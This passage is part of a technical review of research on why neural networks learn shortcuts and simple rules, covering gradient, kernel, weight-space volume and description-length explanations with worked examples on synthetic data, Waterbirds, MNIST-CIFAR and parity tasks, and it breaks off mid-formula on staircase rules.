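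In this task, one input equals the label exactly. A second input, the shortcut, has ten times the amplitude but matches the label in only 90 per cent of training examples. The other 298 inputs are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them. It got fewer than 40 per cent right on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time, and its accuracy stayed below chance even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

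The classifier used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. This can require only small weights. Suppose there are ten exceptions and 3,000 noise inputs. Using the core feature alone gives a sum of squared weights of 1. Using the shortcut instead takes a weight of 0.1, which contributes only 0.01 to the sum. Small weights spread over the noise inputs can then correct the ten exceptions while adding only a few hundredths more, because each example's noise is almost unique.

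Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut outweighs the core feature, with high probability, if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, the input dimensions greatly outnumber the exceptions, and the shortcut's amplitude is large enough. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

A preference for rules with fewer linear pieces cannot explain this result, because the shortcut and the core feature each need one threshold. The classifier fits every training example but still underfits the core feature, even though that feature is more reliable than the shortcut.

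The theorem on gradient starvation cannot explain why the classifier fails on this task. Part of its derivation assumes that each feature is tied almost entirely to a single training example, or to a separate block of examples, and Puli and colleagues point out that their data violate this assumption.

### A threshold against several regions

A network with a hidden layer can compute either a single threshold or a more complex rule with several regions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove that such a network may not use the more complex rule at all. In their data, one threshold on the first input separates the classes. On each of the remaining inputs, positive cases occur at −1 and +1 and negative cases at 0. At least one of these inputs also separates the classes perfectly, but this takes two thresholds.

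Under the theorem's conditions, the trained network depends only on the first input, no matter how many other inputs also predict the label. Its hidden units end up in two groups that respond to that input in opposite directions.

This resembles a multi-region rule competing with a simpler one. However, both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the theorem is about choosing between equally good solutions, not about underfitting. The theorem does not cover a threshold rule that is right for only most of the examples.

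The other conditions are also demanding. The inputs must be independent of each other given the label, the network must be infinitely wide, and training must converge. On the first input, both classes must lie at least 1 from zero, the same distance that separates the positive regions on the other inputs from the negative cases between them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a simple feature with a much smaller amplitude. Morwani and colleagues also prove a version for networks whose weights barely change during training, but only for a narrower dataset whose classes lie at least 7 from zero on the first input.

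The researchers looked for similar behaviour in real images by training a hidden layer of 100 units on fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, three directions out of 2,048 determined almost all the network's answers. Accuracy was 91.9 per cent on ordinary images and 91.5 per cent when the researchers kept those three directions and took the rest from a different image. The other directions also contained useful information, since a second network trained without those three reached high accuracy. The researchers did not establish whether the three directions represent the bird or the background, so the test shows that the network relied on very few directions, but not that it used a shortcut.

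### Features that a kernel learns quickly

Researchers can also calculate learning speed with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network with suitable starting weights, the kernel stays almost constant during training. Researchers can then split the training labels into independent patterns (eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue λ. With squared error, the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks as *e*^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate.

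Suppose one pattern's eigenvalue is 16 times another's. By the time the network has learned 99 per cent of the faster pattern, it has learned only 25 per cent of the slower one. It still eventually learns every pattern with a positive eigenvalue, so a difference in speed alone does not explain why a fully trained network relies on a shortcut.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to compare how sensitive the predictions of two-layer linear and ReLU networks are to a change in a feature's amplitude. In the ReLU network, the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence, where *a* is the feature's amplitude and μ is the distance of each class's centre from zero before amplification. If two features are equally predictive, the more available one always has more influence. If their predictivities are 0.90 and 0.85, the less predictive one needs only about 24 per cent more amplitude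 to have more influence.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. It assumes that the examples in each class lie close together and replaces the ReLU kernel with a polynomial approximation.

They also prove that the linear network has no bias by this measure. But under the same assumptions, changing a feature's amplitude affects only the overall size of the linear network's output, which the measure ignores. The measure would therefore show no bias even in the two-feature classifier, where the larger feature supplies 94 per cent of the score.

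Lim, Kim and Moon, in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, examine which features still matter after training. They assume that the data form clusters and that most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut predicts the label. In a linear network, directions towards large clusters tend to have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the size of the final weight for a cluster under squared error is

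π*r* / (*V* + π*r*²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *r* is the distance of its centre from the origin, and *V* is the average variance within clusters. With *r* = 1 and no variance, every cluster gets a weight of 1, whatever its share. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster containing 45 per cent of the examples gets 0.47, and one containing 5 per cent gets 0.09. Variation within the clusters thus allows the larger ones to keep their dominance after training.

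Large clusters can dominate even when training limits the margin. Spectral decoupling, a penalty on large output scores, stops the margin from growing indefinitely. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty increases, the balance between features under cross-entropy approaches the balance under squared error, which still gives larger clusters more weight. They conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

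This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' findings because the two studies assume different data. The core feature in their task contains no noise, so if there are more examples than inputs, minimising squared error gives that feature a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. In the clustered data, the best linear fit under squared error gives more weight to the larger clusters. Part of the shortcut's dominance there therefore comes from what fits the data best, rather than from a bias of gradient descent.

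Lim and colleagues also measured a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they classified by hair colour. In both datasets, a shortcut label aligned more closely than the true label with the patterns with large eigenvalues. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the comparison was not independent of what the network had learned. In a more direct test, they used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels increased the alignment, as the theory predicts.

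### How ordinary training differs

The results on separable data may also apply when the underlying classes overlap, because a large network can often still fit every training example, which makes the inputs to its last layer separable. Language models in pretraining are usually closer to the non-separable case, because the same words can have several plausible continuations and no model can predict them all with certainty.

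Most of the theorems also assume infinitely small steps without random noise. According to Das and colleagues, the noisy, finite steps of ordinary training can erase effects of the starting weights that infinitely small steps would preserve. This matters most for the staged account, which depends on small starting weights. The kernel account requires the network's features to stay almost fixed, but practical networks learn new ones.

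Training also stops long before a classifier reaches its max-margin limit, so the learning rate and weight decay can make a large difference. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender that the network classified worst. With the same data and loss function, this accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best network was trained with a high learning rate and strong weight decay.

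Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings helped by keeping the margins from growing. Their evidence is a comparison of loss curves from two runs that differed in both settings. In Bombari and Mondelli's linear regression, however, a moderate weight penalty increased reliance on the spurious feature. Weight decay can therefore strengthen or weaken a shortcut, depending on the data and the rest of the training procedure.

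## Theory and tests of how common simple functions are among network weights

Networks may learn simple rules mainly because simple functions take up most of the volume of the space of possible weights, rather than because of gradient descent. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. Many different settings of the weights make a network compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. If simple functions have most of them, almost any method of finding weights that fit the training data will probably find a simple function.

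Even a single unit with random weights computes some functions more often than others. Suppose the input *x* is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if *wx* + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. If *w* and *b* are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, each constant function has a probability of 37.5 per cent and each of the other two has a probability of 12.5 per cent. The constant functions are more common because the values of *wx* + *b* for the two inputs, *b* and *w* + *b*, both include *b* and so usually have the same sign.

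### Counting functions in a small network

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports a similar count for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers. There are 2^128 such lists (about 3 × 10^38), and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

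If all the functions were equally common, the ten billion draws would almost certainly all have produced different functions. Instead, the *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7*r*), so the most common one made up about 1.1 per cent of the draws. Extending this curve to all 2^128 functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of this size can confirm only about ten of those orders.

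The researchers measured complexity by how well a function's list of 128 answers compresses. All the common functions compressed well. They also tended to have short logical formulas and low sensitivity to changes in the input.

The theory behind this result gives an upper limit on how common a function can be:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*).

*P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute the function *f*, *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's description length, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network. A common function always has a short description, because it can be identified by how the random weights are drawn and its place in the list of most frequent results. A function without a short description therefore cannot be common. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit on *P*(*f*). Simple functions can still be rare, and the theory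 does not prove that any particular network is biased towards them.

Direct counting is impossible for realistic training sets, so Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated the random network by a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of a very wide network with random weights. They estimated *P*, the share of random weights that gives the right label to all *m* training examples. A standard theorem then limits the test error ε of a network drawn at random from those that fit:

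−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/*P*) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the limit for a convolutional network was 13.4 per cent and its actual error was 2.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 48.5 and 32.0 per cent.

The limit for the digits implies that *P* was roughly 10^−620. The average *P* for an arbitrary set of 10,000 yes-or-no labels is much smaller, at 10^−3010. Random weights are therefore far more likely to fit labels that follow a pattern than labels without one.

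To apply this to trained networks, the researchers had to assume that training picks each function that fits the training data about as often as random sampling would. They tested this assumption on the seven-input network and found close agreement, with some scatter. They trained with Adam and another variant of SGD because plain SGD did not fit the data.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

A link between simplicity and good performance could have another cause, so testing whether the bias toward simple functions improves performance requires changing that bias, which is hard in ReLU networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it in tanh networks by drawing the random weights from a wider bell curve. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training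 labels, so a learner with no preference among them does no better than chance on the test inputs.

When the target function was simple, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and for very complex targets both kinds of network did badly.

Even with the weaker bias, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as common as the average function. But the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so complex functions can still be more common in total. If each extra bit makes an individual function 2^0.8 times rarer, a function 50 bits longer than another is about a trillion times rarer, but there are 2^50 times as many functions of the longer length. Together, the longer functions come up about 1,000 times as often as the shorter ones. If each extra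 bit makes a function exactly twice as rare, the two effects cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. The networks with the stronger bias came close to this.

Mingard and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits *m* random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^*m*. They multiplied this probability by how common functions of each complexity are, and the resulting predictions closely matched what trained networks learned. For example, a rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has about a 0.12 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. It would have to be about 850 times as common among random weights as the correct rule to emerge as often, which corresponds to a description about 10 bits shorter.

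A strong bias can therefore lead to the wrong rule. The strongly biased networks typically learned a function that was simpler than the target and fitted all 64 training examples but failed on some other examples. The weakly biased networks typically learned a function that was too complex.

The wider bell curve also changes where gradient descent starts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abundance, but a Gaussian process calculation without gradient descent gave closely matching results. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider starting weights also led to more errors. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD may add its own biases, especially when networks learn new features. They aim to explain why large networks generalise at all, rather than why one training setup works better than another.

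### Searching without gradients

If networks generalise because simple functions are common among their possible weights, networks found without gradient descent should generalise too. An early test, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), trained the same image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 others, and all 13 generalised far better than a linear model. One of the 2 others, ProxProp, chooses its updates by solving least-squares problems, but it still improves the weights step by step, much as gradient descent does.

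Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested methods including random search, which draws complete sets of weights until one fits the training data, and pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help. These methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD when the training sets were small.

They could test only small training sets because random search quickly becomes impractical. If random weights had an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each example right, fitting 10 examples would take about 1,000 draws and fitting 30 would take about a billion. The bias towards simple functions improves these odds for patterned labels, but the estimated chance of fitting 10,000 digits is still 10^−620, far too small for random search.

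Networks with comparable accuracy on similar test data may also have learned different rules. These experiments therefore support the volume hypothesis as an explanation of ordinary generalisation, but provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

Theoretical work has since found a case where the search method does matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses matrix factorisation, a simplified network that represents a table of numbers as a product of matrices, one per layer. The paper proves that solutions found by random search generalise worse as the layers get wider, and that gradient descent does better in this setting. Adding layers, however, makes random search generalise better. Gradient descent's advantage contradicts the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, that any search that fits the data would generalise equally well, though matrix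 factorisation is much simpler than an image or language network.

### How the activation function changes the bias

Teney and colleagues investigated which parts of a network make simple functions common. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and measured the frequencies in the pattern of outputs. Nearly every network with ReLU activations (the nonlinear step in each unit) computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations computed much more complex functions when they had more layers or larger weights.

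The difference comes partly from how each activation responds to scaling. Doubling the weights and bias of a ReLU unit doubles its output, while doubling those of a tanh unit makes its step steeper. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity, both favoured simple functions. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, favoured complex ones. Width had no effect. This fits poorly with the result on matrix factorisation, although this study measured complexity before training and the matrix factorisation study measured how well fitted solutions generalise.

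Untrained transformers showed similar effects. GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly repetitive sequences when its weights were random. Replacing its usual activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences less repetitive.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network did not generalise. They report that Chiang and colleagues' results hold with a different loss function but not when this network replaces the standard one. This is good evidence that the success of random search depends on the architecture.

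Trained networks kept much of the bias they had at the start. In one task, a network had to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers from 0 to 15 left a remainder of at most *M*/2 when divided by *M*. The correct answer switches between yes and no as the sum grows, and it switches more often when *M* is smaller. A ReLU network solved the task for *M* = 10. For *M* = 7 and *M* = 4, it could fit all the training examples but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a factor that multiplies the input to each activation. The best factor was larger for the harder versions.

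They varied the same factor to change which shortcut a network took. Each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour intensity indicated the correct number. With a small factor, two-layer networks relied on the colour. Their accuracy at reading the digit was highest with a medium factor and fell with a large one.

This is some of the most direct evidence that architecture affects shortcuts, since the data and the training method stayed the same. But the factor also affects training, because a weight update of a given size changes a unit's input more when the factor is large. The networks may therefore have differed in how fast they learned each cue as well as in which functions were common.

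The complexity of the starting function alone does not seem to explain the bias towards simple solutions. Teney and colleagues used an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one, but training did not produce a complex solution.

The bias towards simple functions helps when the real pattern is simple and hurts on the remainder task with small *M*. In a less artificial example, Şirin and colleagues studied images of textiles and tissue, where reliance on coarse patterns reduced accuracy even on similar test images. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long been hard to solve, because a trivial rule that seems to work is probably a shortcut.

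### Shortcut solutions in the space of weights

Scimeca and colleagues compared the weights of networks that relied on different cues. A network trained on images where colour, scale, shape and orientation all gave the label nearly always relies on colour. To get networks that used the other cues, the researchers trained each network on images where only one cue matched the label. All of these networks also fit the original images, so they are alternative solutions to the same task.

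They then moved the weights a small distance in random directions and measured the loss on the original images. The loss rose slowly around the colour solution and steeply around the orientation solution. In a space with many dimensions, small differences in width produce huge differences in volume. A region 10 per cent wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 10^41 times the volume.

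But flatness is an unreliable measure of volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that rescaling the weights can make a flat solution sharp. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next leaves the function unchanged but changes how sensitive the loss is to the weights in both layers.

A second test measured how far the researchers could move the weights before further training led to a different cue. Networks that started far from the colour solution still returned to it, while networks that started away from the other solutions increasingly switched to colour. The distances followed the order colour, shape, scale, orientation. This only partly matches the order of preference and complexity, in which scale came before shape.

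On photographs of faces, the distances followed the order of preference, which was ethnicity, then gender, then age. But networks retrained from altered weights did not clearly come to rely on any one of the three cues.

In a third test, the researchers found a curved path between the colour and orientation solutions along which the loss stayed near zero. Networks along most of the path relied on colour, and they switched to orientation near the orientation end.

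Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions based on simple cues are more abundant, and that this is why networks learn them. The evidence is suggestive, but none of the tests directly measures the volume of weight space these solutions occupy. The second test tracks where training leads from each starting point, so its result depends on the optimiser. A single path also covers almost none of a space with thousands of dimensions.

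### Description length and the amount of data

How common a function is among random weights does not depend on the training data. The amount of data does matter in the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, which predicts that a network trained on *N* examples will choose the rule with the lowest total

*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to state the rule and *D* is the average number of extra bits needed per label, compared with the best possible predictions.

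Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to state and needs 0.3 extra bits per label, while an exact rule takes 2,000 bits to state and needs no extra bits per label. The totals are equal at 6,000 examples, where the 1,800 bits saved by stating the shortcut instead of the exact rule equal the 6,000 × 0.3 extra bits for the labels. With more examples, the exact rule has the smaller total.

More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. Suppose the training data contain a third option, a rule of 5,000 bits that combines several unreliable cues and predicts the training labels even better than the intended rule. If it saves another 0.1 bits per label, the totals are:

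| Examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Complex unreliable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 2,100 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,200 | 12,000 | 5,000 |

The shortcut has the lowest total below 6,000 examples, the intended rule between 6,000 and 30,000, and the complex rule above 30,000.

Marty and colleagues tested both switches on a version of Colored MNIST, a standard dataset of coloured handwritten digits. A small fully connected network had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. In the test of the first switch, the digit always gave the right label, and the colour matched the label 75 per cent of the time. Encoding the labels using colour alone therefore takes about 0.81 more bits per label than using the digit. The network relied mainly on colour when it was trained on few examples and switched to the digit when it was trained on more.

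For the second switch, the digit gave the right label 85 per cent of the time. Colour was linked to the label in one direction for half the images and in the opposite direction for the rest, so it had no overall link. One of 100 patterns in the last column of pixels showed which half an image belonged to, and a network that had memorised them all could combine them with colour to predict every label. Reliance on the digit rose with the amount of data, peaked in the range where the network relied mainly on the intended rule, and then fell as the network learned the patterns.

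To predict the switching points, the researchers estimated *L* by training networks on data where only one cue was informative. For each network, they added up the gaps between its prediction error on new examples during training and its final error. A rule therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Adding more patterns to memorise delayed the second switch.

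The test avoids circularity because it predicts which of several competing cues a network will choose from how the network learns each cue separately. But the estimate of *L* comes from networks with the same architecture and optimiser as those it is meant to explain, so it cannot show whether the architecture or the optimiser makes a rule hard to learn. The account also treats the candidate rules as alternatives that use separate features, whereas the real networks shifted gradually from one rule to another and mixed them.

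Another prediction is that pretraining should make complex rules easier to learn, because the network has already learned part of what it needs. This agrees with experiments by Park and colleagues, in which features learned from other images greatly reduced reliance on texture.

### Comparing the volume and gradient explanations

The two explanations often predict the same shortcut, even in the linear classifier with features 4*y* and *y*. Suppose we repeatedly draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only the classifiers that label the training examples correctly. When the two features disagree on a test example, about 84 per cent of these classifiers follow the larger one. With equal amplitudes, the figure would be 50 per cent. A classifier trained by gradient descent from zero always follows the larger feature. A bias towards large-amplitude features therefore already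 exists among random weights, and gradient descent strengthens it.

This example also separates abundance from description length, since the two features are equally easy to describe. The task of Puli and colleagues shows the difference more clearly. Naming either the core feature or the shortcut takes about eight bits, but the shortcut is wrong for a tenth of the examples, which adds almost half a bit per label. By this count, the classifier should rely on the core feature after very few examples, yet it still relied on the shortcut with 1,000. Measuring *L* by how quickly the classifier learns each feature could make the account fit this result, but *L* would then reflect amplitude and the optimiser as well as simplicity.

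The explanations differ most over how much the optimiser matters. If networks learned simple functions because those functions are common among network weights, changing the optimiser should make little difference. Şirin and colleagues found that networks relied on coarse patterns with several optimisers, learning rates and levels of weight decay. On CelebA, however, Puli and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight decay made a large difference. The weight decay results are ambiguous evidence, because favouring small weights also changes which functions are common among the weights that training is likely to reach.

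Gradient explanations also predict effects of timing. Gradient starvation, for instance, depends on which feature the network learns first. The volume hypothesis makes no prediction about the order in which a network learns features, because it concerns only the set of solutions that fit the training data.

A direct test would train one architecture on data with two competing features, once with gradient descent and once with a gradient-free search, then compare the networks on examples where the features disagree. If both methods produced the same reliance on the shortcut, gradient descent would not be needed to explain it. Random search could fit only small training sets, however. Simple rules also have their largest advantage in description length on small training sets, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

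The volume hypothesis concerns which function training finds among those that fit the data, so it explains least when training fails to fit the data at all. The lack of information in the gradient better explains why a network fails to learn a 30-bit parity, for example.

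## Experiments on rules with several regions

A network may miss part of a multi-region rule because a simpler rule already fits the data, or because following the gradient does not lead it to the missing part. A small example helps to distinguish these causes. Let *x* be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a positive label if *x* is below 0.2 or at least 0.5, and a negative label otherwise. The single threshold "*x* is at least 0.5" gives the right label for 80 per cent of examples, and no other threshold does better. It mislabels only the examples with *x* below 0.2, so only those examples provide evidence that a region is missing.

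A network can represent the full rule with just two ReLU units. It can use them to compute the score |*x* − 0.35| − 0.15, which is positive in both regions and negative between them.

A network that has learned only the threshold also has plenty of error left to learn from. Two-fifths of the examples below 0.5 are positive, so it should give every example there a 40 per cent chance of being positive. Its average cross-entropy loss is then 0.34, compared with 0.61 for a network that gives every example the overall rate of 70 per cent. The gradient from each example in the left region is 0.6, up from 0.3 before the network learned the threshold. Learning the threshold therefore strengthens the signal from the left region, whereas in gradient starvation, learning the early feature removes the signal for the later one.

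Even the 80 per cent solution needs a nonlinear network. A linear classifier's probability has to rise smoothly with *x*, and the best fit under cross-entropy puts the boundary near *x* = 0.16, which gives an accuracy of only about 54 per cent.

Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove that gradient descent can fully learn rules with several regions. They study networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained with infinitely small steps. If the labels change sign at most *r* times, a wide enough network fits every training example with high probability. It then converges to a function with at most 32*r* + 67 linear pieces, so it also does well on new data. The required width depends on the shortest interval over which the label stays the same, not on the number of examples.

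The proof's requirements are far from ordinary practice. For the two-region rule and 90 per cent confidence, its formula gives a requirement of about 140,000 hidden units. The hidden layer's starting weights must also be enormous, and their required size grows with the square of the number of examples. The theorem therefore shows that having two regions does not make the rule unlearnable, but it does not guarantee that a small network with ordinary settings will learn it.

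### Bands beside a single threshold

Shah and colleagues studied rules of the same form competing with simpler ones. Their synthetic examples have 50 coordinates. Along some of these, positive and negative examples alternate in bands, which the researchers call slabs, with gaps between them. The two-region rule would be a three-band feature without gaps. In the dataset LMS-5, one coordinate separates the classes at a single threshold and the other 49 have five bands each. In MS-(5,7), one coordinate has five bands and the other 49 have seven each. Each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly, and a random rotation mixes the coordinates before the network receives them.

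To find out which coordinates a network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some coordinates across the test examples. Marty and colleagues later used the same test. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to the AUC used in the X-ray studies. Chance is again 0.5.

Scrambling the simplest coordinate reduced the score to 0.5 on both datasets. Scrambling all the others left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' outputs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks gave the same result, as did a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one simple coordinate and 249 banded ones. Changing the activation function, the optimiser or the scale of the starting weights made no difference, nor did using dropout, which switches off random units during training.

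The networks could learn the bands. When the researchers removed the simplest coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy using the banded ones. The results on MS-(5,7) also suggest that networks can learn bands, since the feature those networks relied on has five.

Given how Shah and colleagues distributed examples among the bands, the best single threshold on a five-band coordinate classifies about 69 per cent of examples correctly. The networks still learned the complete pattern, even though this partly accurate threshold was available. In LMS-5, they didn't use the bands because a different coordinate was enough to classify every example correctly.

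Networks could lose a banded rule they had already learned. In one experiment, training began from a network that relied on seven-band coordinates, and the new data also contained a one-threshold coordinate. By the end of training, the network relied on both. Networks that started halfway between the original network and a random one, or closer to the random one, ended up relying on the threshold alone.

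Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about a one-threshold feature paired with a three-band feature, the combination Morwani and colleagues later studied. After a few large steps of gradient descent, the network's weights on the one-threshold feature are large, while those on the three-band feature have barely moved from their starting values. The theorem covers only this early stage of training, and its network has no bias terms, which makes a band around zero awkward to represent.

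### When the simple coordinate makes mistakes

Networks trained on the noisy version of these data, in which the simple coordinate is uninformative for a tenth of the examples, come closer to underfitting. The researchers trained six fully connected networks, trying 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. With the best settings, the networks reached 98.4 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training data but only 94.0 to 94.9 per cent on the test data. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance. The networks had learned the simple rule and memorised most of its exceptions.

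Memorisation removes the errors that could have led a network to learn the bands, but the networks also failed to learn them when stronger weight decay prevented memorisation. Accuracy stayed at 95 per cent on both training and test data even after 10 million updates. Strong weight decay may also have penalised the seven-band rule too heavily, because a sharply alternating function needs larger weights than a single threshold.

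Combining several networks did not help either. In a harder version of the task, the training set was smaller and the simple coordinate was uninformative for half of the examples. Single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten all got 75 per cent of test examples right. The networks all relied on the same coordinate, so they made the same mistakes.

### Digits joined to vehicles

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images by joining handwritten digits to photographs from CIFAR-10. In their dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, one class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, classified new pairs perfectly. Scrambling the digits reduced their scores to between 0.50 and 0.52, but scrambling the vehicles left them at 1.00. Two other choices of digits and photographs gave similar results.

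*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* reports nearly the same outcome for newly trained networks. Accuracy was 48 per cent with scrambled digits and 99.9 per cent with scrambled vehicles. Adding a penalty that favours simpler functions changed each figure by at most 0.1 percentage points.

These images are weaker evidence of simplicity bias than the synthetic data. One of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached only 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so in practice the digits were the more reliable cue as well as the simpler one. A learner that optimised only for accuracy would also rely mainly on the digits. But it could still gain something from the vehicles when a digit was hard to read, and the networks did not use the vehicles at all.

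Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make a network use the vehicles. A weight matrix can be split into independent directions ordered by how strongly they affect the output. Yunis used the strongest directions to represent the features a network has learned. A fully connected network with ordinary training behaved as Shah and colleagues had described. Swapping zeros and ones made almost all its answers wrong, but swapping cars and trucks had no effect.

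Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same images, preventing each from using the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix in all the networks before it. The earlier networks in the series relied on finer details of the digits, and only later ones began to rely on the vehicles. For late networks, swapping the vehicles made more than 60 per cent of answers wrong. Accuracy on ordinary new images fell over the series because the remaining features were less reliable.

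This is consistent with the earlier result, since the vehicles gained influence only after Yunis had blocked most of the digit information. It also shows that the blocking can work without anyone telling the network which half of the picture is the shortcut. The networks from early rounds may also have represented the vehicles without using them. A linear classifier using the internal activity of five such networks could distinguish cars from trucks 65 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for networks from late rounds. The late-round figure varied by about 4 points between runs, so the difference is uncertain.

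*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation for the extreme cases: if simple features classify the training set perfectly, a two-layer network effectively loses the others, including the random features it started with. The paper suggests that changing the weights less during training might preserve them.

### Parity

A parity rule has no simple part that a network can learn first. If the label is the parity of three bits, a network that uses only one or two of them is right exactly half the time, no better than a network that uses none.

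The lack of information in the gradient follows from how parities relate to each other. Write labels as +1 and −1, and let *g*(*x*) be the change in the network's output on input *x* when one weight moves slightly. With squared error, the labels affect the gradient for that weight only through the average of *y* × *g*(*x*). Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. It follows that, for a fixed *g*,

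Σ (average of *parity* × *g*)² = average of *g*²,

where the sum runs over all 2^*d* parities of *d* bits. The total is fixed, so the typical parity receives only a 1/2^*d* share of it. This gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

The problem is easier if the designer limits how many bits matter. There are about a million parities of 20 bits, but only 4,845 of them use exactly four bits. According to Paren's summary of earlier work, standard networks can learn such sparse parities in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length, and the power is larger when more bits matter. The loss stays flat for most of training and then drops suddenly, although the weights on the relevant bits have been growing all along.

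Paren's own experiments show how much the outcome depends on data and training time. The table gives a transformer's accuracy on 18-bit inputs whose label is the parity of nine hidden bits. One set of runs lasted 10,000 steps, and the other lasted 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | Proportional steps: training | Proportional steps: test |
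|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not tested | not tested | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the network memorised the training set. With 80,000 examples, it learned nothing in 10,000 steps but learned the rule perfectly in 100,000. The two runs with 8,000 examples used the same number of steps, so the difference between their results gives an idea of the random variation.

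A larger network did not make up for too little training. A transformer twice as wide, trained on 30 times the data but for only twice as many steps, did worse than the smaller one. Fully connected networks made better use of data. In 10,000 steps, they reliably learned rules on inputs of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000.

Low test accuracy on parity can mean that the network memorised the examples, needed more time, or had a gradient too weak for any practical amount of training. Training accuracy distinguishes the first case from the other two.

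### Staircases

Some rules of several bits do reward partial progress. A staircase rule uses a sum like the one Abbe and colleagues studied, in which each term helps a network learn the next. With bits written as +1 and −1, a three-bit version gives a positive label when

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ ≥ 0.

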